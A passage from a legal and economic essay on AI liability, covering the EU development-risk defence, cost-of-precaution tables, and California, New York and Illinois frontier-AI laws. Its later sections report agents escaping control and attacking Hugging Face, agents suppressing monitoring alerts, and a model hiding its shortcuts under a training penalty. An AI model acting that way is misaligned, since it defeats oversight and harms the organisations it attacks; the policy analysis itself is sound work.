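The rule for technically difficult cases is probably the most useful for claims about chatbots. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity, and a claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Plaintiffs in the Raines' position would also benefit from the duty to disclose, because a developer that withheld its monitoring records would face a presumption that its product was defective.

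### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a developer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This is the Directive's main rule on unmodelled risk, and it means the injured person bears the loss from undiscoverable defects.

The defence covers only a small share of the risks a developer failed to think of, because Recital 52 sets the standard as the most advanced objective knowledge that was accessible, not what the developer knew.

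| Why the developer's analysis missed the defect | Does the defence work? |
|---|---|
| Researchers had published the problem, but the developer had not read their work | No |
| An existing test would have revealed it, but the developer did not run the test | No |
| Experts knew of this kind of failure, but nobody could have predicted this instance | Probably not |
| No existing method could have revealed it | Yes |

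Many unmodelled risks belong in the first two rows. For example, the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms led to no known injury, but the defect was discoverable even though it wasn't considered, since anyone who checked the settings could have found it.

Article 11 considers the knowledge that existed when the product reached the market "or" while it was under the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, academics discover a dangerous flaw in June, and the flaw injures someone in September. The developer might use the "or" to argue that only knowledge from January counts. But the recital mentions only the period of control, which supports the claimant, and a developer that could have fixed the flaw before September has a weak case for relying on what it knew in January.

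Member states may keep existing national rules that withdraw the defence, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if the public interest justifies it. The argument for keeping the defence is that a manufacturer cannot prevent what nobody can discover, so making it pay would discourage new products without making them safer. The argument against is that the manufacturer chose to release a poorly understood product and can spread the cost over all its customers, while an injured person cannot. The second argument is stronger for AI than for most products, because a developer can also spend more on finding out how its models fail.

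### Whether admitting a risk weakens the defence

Developers publish long lists of things that can go wrong with their models. A claimant will use such a list to argue that the defect was discoverable.

An English ruling on the old directive, *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), supports this. More than 100 people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The blood service knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period it had no test to identify which donations were infected. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so once the risk was known, the service could not rely on the defence even if it had no way to detect the virus in a particular bag. The ruling does not bind courts in the EU, and the new Directive has no case law yet.

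A language model's false answers are quite like the infected bags, since developers know that some will occur but cannot tell which. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer that has published a rate of medical errors could not argue that a particular error was undiscoverable. This would make little difference to most developers, because chatbots are widely known to invent facts and the defence was never realistic.

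For less familiar risks, the usefulness of a developer's admission to a claimant depends on how specific it is. If Astra destroyed someone's files by misusing a secret credential, the similar incident in its system card would be strong evidence that the defect was discoverable. Anthropic's warning to investors that new capabilities may not come to light until after release is far less useful, because any complex product may have undiscovered defects and the warning identifies none.

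This gives developers a weaker legal reason to be vague than it first appears. A company has to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, which it cannot do if its own staff had discovered it, whether or not they published the finding. Courts can order the company to disclose the internal records. According to National Law Review, American claimants will probably seek the same kinds of document, including safety evaluations and records of adversarial testing.

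Publication also affects competitors. The defence depends on what knowledge was accessible to anyone, so every developer has to take into account Google's description of how a training penalty led a model to hide its shortcuts. A rival that made the same mistake in 2027 could not argue that the problem was unknown, although Google would have lost the defence too by publishing.

An admission does not prove that the product was defective, since people are not entitled to expect a product with no risk. It may even help the developer by showing that the company looked for problems and dealt with the worst ones, particularly in countries or claims where fault matters. Silence still has one practical advantage for the developer, because injured people who have never heard of a risk are less likely to suspect the product, and most will never ask a court for the records.

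## Laws that tie liability to published safety statements

Legislators in Congress and several American states have tried to attach legal consequences to what developers publish about risk. Some laws penalise false statements, while some bills would reduce a developer's liability if it publishes enough documents. Which approach makes AI safer depends on how liability affects what a company spends on preventing harm.

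### How liability affects spending on safety

In the standard account, by Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell, a developer adds safeguards until the next one would cost more than the liability it avoids. Suppose a system could cause a $10 million harm, with a probability of 10 percent if the developer spends nothing on safety, 4 percent if it spends $100,000 and 1 percent if it spends $300,000.

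| Spending on safety | Chance of harm | Expected liability if the developer pays in full | Total cost if it pays in full | Total cost if a cap limits liability to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
| $100,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $500,000 | $104,000 |
| $300,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $400,000 | $301,000 |

Under full liability, the developer spends $300,000 because that gives the lowest total cost. Under the cap, spending nothing is cheapest, and the expected harm is $1 million instead of $100,000.

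Partial liability can lead a developer to take some precautions but not others. The first $100,000 spent on precautions is worthwhile to the developer only if it expects each harm to cost it more than about $1.7 million. The next $200,000 lowers the chance of harm by 3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only above about $6.7 million. If half of the people harmed sue and win, the developer expects to pay $5 million per harm, so it spends only $100,000.

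The example assumes strict liability. Under negligence the developer pays only if it took too little care. If a court would treat $300,000 as reasonable care, the developer still spends that much, because it then owes nothing. The residual risk, $100,000 of expected harm, falls on the developer under strict liability but on the victims under negligence.

Users can also prevent harm by checking, though people who never use the system can't. Suppose that, after the developer has spent its $300,000, users could halve the remaining risk by spending $20,000 worth of their time on checking. This would be worth doing because it would prevent $50,000 of expected harm. But users who expect full compensation have no financial reason to check, which is why courts often reduce the award when the injured person was careless. A liability cap gives users a strong reason to check, but only if they know how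 large the risk is, which terms of use don't state.

This model leaves out several things. A developer that values its reputation may spend more than liability alone would justify. Insurance weakens the incentive to take care unless the insurer inspects companies and charges careless ones more. Insolvency acts as a cap on liability, because a company with $2 million in assets cannot pay more than that, so it would spend $100,000 in the example even under full liability. The model also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities. A court that cannot tell how careful a developer was will struggle to apply a negligence rule, and this is the best economic argument for making developers publish safety statements.

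### California's penalty for false statements

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, covers developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, a large developer has to:

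- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it;
- publish a justification within 30 days if it materially changes the framework;
- publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model, for which a system card is enough;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risk from models it uses internally, which stay confidential.

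No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the ban faces no fine under that clause.

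The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be "foreseeable and material" and concern a single incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful oversight, or escapes control. The ban would not cover a false claim about the accuracy of a model's medical answers, or a statement about a risk that nobody could have foreseen.

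SB 53's duties add to those under other laws without replacing them, and people who suffer harm keep their usual rights to sue. If liability in the worked example is capped at $100,000 but the developer has promised in its framework to take the $300,000 precautions, breaking that promise could cost it another $1 million. Keeping the promise becomes cheaper once the chance of paying that penalty exceeds about 29 percent.

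That result depends on the developer having made a specific promise. A promise of only "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to break. The penalty is also small compared with the cost of delaying a major model, unless the attorney general can prove many violations.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), the group claimed that the model had crossed OpenAI's "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity but lacked the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the extra safeguards applied more narrowly, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Ambiguous rules make it easier for a developer to defend itself, so a penalty for breaking a framework gives companies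 some reason to write it loosely.

The California legislature weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to California Assembly staff, the changes included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, adding the good-faith exemption, and keeping assessments of internal models from the public. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

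The good-faith exemption has a reasonable purpose. Any honest estimate of a rare risk can turn out to be wrong, and a developer that faced a fine for every such error would stop publishing estimates. But the exemption also gives extra protection to vague statements that hardly need it, such as a rating of "low" with no number behind it, which is already hard to prove false.

### New York and Illinois

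New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposed amendments as a complete rewrite of the bill, which state senator Andrew Gounardes and assembly member Alex Bores sponsored. Legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed.

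Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. It adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Davis Polk notes that large developers must publish frameworks and follow them. New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office could ask for more precise frameworks without waiting for a new law.

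Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core duties as substantially the same as those in California and New York. Unlike California's SB 53, the Illinois law requires independent audits, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig lists failure to obtain an audit among the violations that carry a fine.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
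|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In force | 1 January 2027 | Core duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who seeks penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### An attack outside the reporting rules

The first serious test of SB 53 was the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. About 1,200 AI agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a hearing on 10 August, a state emergency official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

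Losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can be reportable without an injury, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Assembly staff recorded that legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. This change removed many of the near misses from which a regulator could learn most. Aviation regulators, by contrast, collect reports of planes that nearly collided.

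OpenAI disclosed the attack without being legally required to. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company later asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger protection against models getting round a developer's own controls.

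California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

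The older laws suit this case better because unfair competition law covers misleading business statements generally, so the state does not have to show that the statements concerned a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation, along with court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The total would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. Eighty incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000, while a million separately misled customers would cost them $5 billion. No court has ruled on these issues.

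### What an admission costs

Supporters of publication duties expect them to improve care, because a company that has to describe its safeguards in public will want good ones. Sceptics expect companies to improve their documents instead, and to leave out anything a plaintiff could quote. California's suit gives the sceptics some evidence. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, used OpenAI's own publications against it, including its disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and a research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

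The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Bonta's office called it "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI's own earlier warnings about AI cyberattacks make that charge easier to prove. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the detailed technical reports it had published since the attack.

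The state's main accusation concerns OpenAI's reassurances about its safeguards, and it also accuses the company of withholding details from investigators. A company that had offered no reassurances and disclosed more to investigators would have been less exposed to these accusations. Lawyers who read the complaint might reasonably advise a client to stop making confident promises about its safeguards, which would be an improvement if the promises were false.

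The opposing predictions can be compared in the same model. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that has a 4 percent chance of causing $10 million in harm, and a $200,000 fix would lower that chance to 1 percent. Suppose also that people who are harmed win 20 percent of their cases if the developer kept quiet and 80 percent if it published the flaw.

| Developer's choice | Cost of the fix | Expected liability | Total |
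|---|---|---|---|
| Stay quiet, leave the flaw | $0 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Stay quiet, fix the flaw | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Publish, leave the flaw | $0 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Publish, fix the flaw | $200,000 | $80,000 | $280,000 |

A developer that publishes the flaw will also fix it, as the supporters predict. But the sceptics are also right that it would rather stay quiet, which saves it $200,000. A duty to publish improves care only if the developer expects concealment to cost more than $200,000. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, the developer would need to expect a more than 20 percent chance of paying it in full.

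Under SB 53, a developer's chance of being penalized for leaving out a flaw depends on whether the omission counts as a violation and whether anyone finds out. The law does not require developers to list every problem, but it bans misleading statements, and a summary of test results that omitted the worst one could well be misleading. The law also forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report violations or serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Legislators removed contractors from these protections, although contractors do much of the rating and testing of models.

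Confidential reporting makes it less risky for developers to admit problems. Reports of critical incidents and the summaries about internal models are exempt from California's public records law, so a plaintiff cannot get them through a records request. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents in anonymous, combined form. The state may learn more this way than it would from public documents, but customers get no information that would help them choose between developers.

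Some developers voluntarily publish damaging facts, as Anthropic did in its 2026 risk reports. Concern for reputation, which the model leaves out, probably explains much of this. It is a less dependable motive than a penalty because it works best on companies that market themselves on safety.

### Immunity in return for documents

The federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would make it easier for developers to be candid about risk by removing their liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on 12 June 2025, and the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025) records its referral to the Commerce Committee. The bill has not moved since, according to PolicySoup's bill tracker, *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

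The bill would protect developers from civil liability for errors their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors or lawyers, use it to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to do three things:

- publish and maintain a model card, which VentureBeat describes as covering training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses and limitations;
- publish a model specification, meaning the full system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behaviour;
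- give professionals clear documentation of the system's limitations and the ways it fails.

According to LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025*, the developer could redact trade secrets from the specification only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Most developers now publish less than these conditions would require.

Lummis denied that the bill creates "blanket immunity". She argued in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) that professionals would remain responsible for their advice and would have the information to choose their tools well. The first worked example can support her argument. If the hospital pays for every harm, a tool with a 1 percent chance of harm is worth $900,000 more to it than a tool with a 10 percent chance. The safer tool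 costs the developer only $300,000 more to make, so the hospital can cover that cost and still gain.

That bargain works only if the hospital knows both percentages. The documents on VentureBeat's list would include test scores and limitations, but not necessarily an estimate of how often patients would come to harm. A hospital that cannot tell the two tools apart will buy the cheaper one, and an immune developer then has no reason to make the safer one. If a careful doctor relies on a wrong answer that no reasonable doctor would have caught, the patient bears the loss, because the doctor was not negligent and the developer is immune. The EU's new product liability rules take nearly the opposite approach and forbid contracts that exclude liability for injuries.

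Illinois SB 3444 would have gone further, because it covered catastrophes and was not limited to professional users. State senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, and OpenAI supported it, according to PPC Land. The bill would have applied to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or $100 million of computing. It would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms", a category meant for mass-casualty disasters, if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could instead have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements, or through an agreement with a federal agency, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page.

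The bill would have removed liability for negligence that fell short of recklessness. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take reasonable care. For example, someone might switch off a filter by mistake and nobody might check it for a year.

The conditions would have done little to replace that liability. The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires that the developer "adhered to that safety and security protocol prior to the release" of the model. Under a literal reading, a developer could follow its protocol until launch day, stop monitoring the model the next week, and keep its immunity unless its conduct was reckless. The bill would also have given developers a reason not to disclose known dangers in their protocols, because a published admission that a developer knew of a danger and released the model anyway is good evidence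 of recklessness.

A supporter of immunity could argue that liability for a catastrophe such as a pandemic is already weak because no company could pay for the damage. This insolvency problem is a good reason to rely on inspections and rules for the largest harms, but it does little to justify immunity at $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay.

SB 3444 went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 and has not advanced since. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which penalises false statements and does not include SB 3444's liability shield.

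### Outside auditors

The laws and bills above all depend on someone checking the documents. In September 2026, California addressed this with SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors. Developers in California still do not need an audit to do business, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that under one of the laws an audit can help a company reduce its liability for AI harms. This is a milder form of the bargain in the RISE Act. It is also better if the audit is good, because the company has to show an outsider's findings as well as its own.

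AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state from 2029 and to keep their reports for at least ten years, and it bars them from reviewing their own earlier work. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some deadlines in the two laws by about a year. He also raised the idea of placing auditors inside frontier companies.

At the federal level the main commitment is voluntary. President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

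1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, and keep them from gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the rest and receives the auditors' reports.

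On 3 December the White House announced dates for these steps after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

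A company that misses these dates faces no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord also sets no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose an auditor and agree with it on what to examine. Six favourable audits might therefore have used six different standards. Companies have four weeks to hire auditors, who will have to start on safeguards they know little about and whose clients can replace them.

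An audit can still change the developer's decision in the model. If it raises the chance that someone discovers a concealed flaw from 5 percent to 30 percent, the expected penalty for misleading statements, with a $1 million fine, rises from $50,000 to $300,000, and the developer in the example above would publish the flaw and fix it. This requires the findings to reach someone who can impose the penalty. Under the accord, they go to the company's own board, but a state attorney general could demand them in an investigation. If the company has publicly promised outside audits and working controls, a court can compare those promises with what it did.
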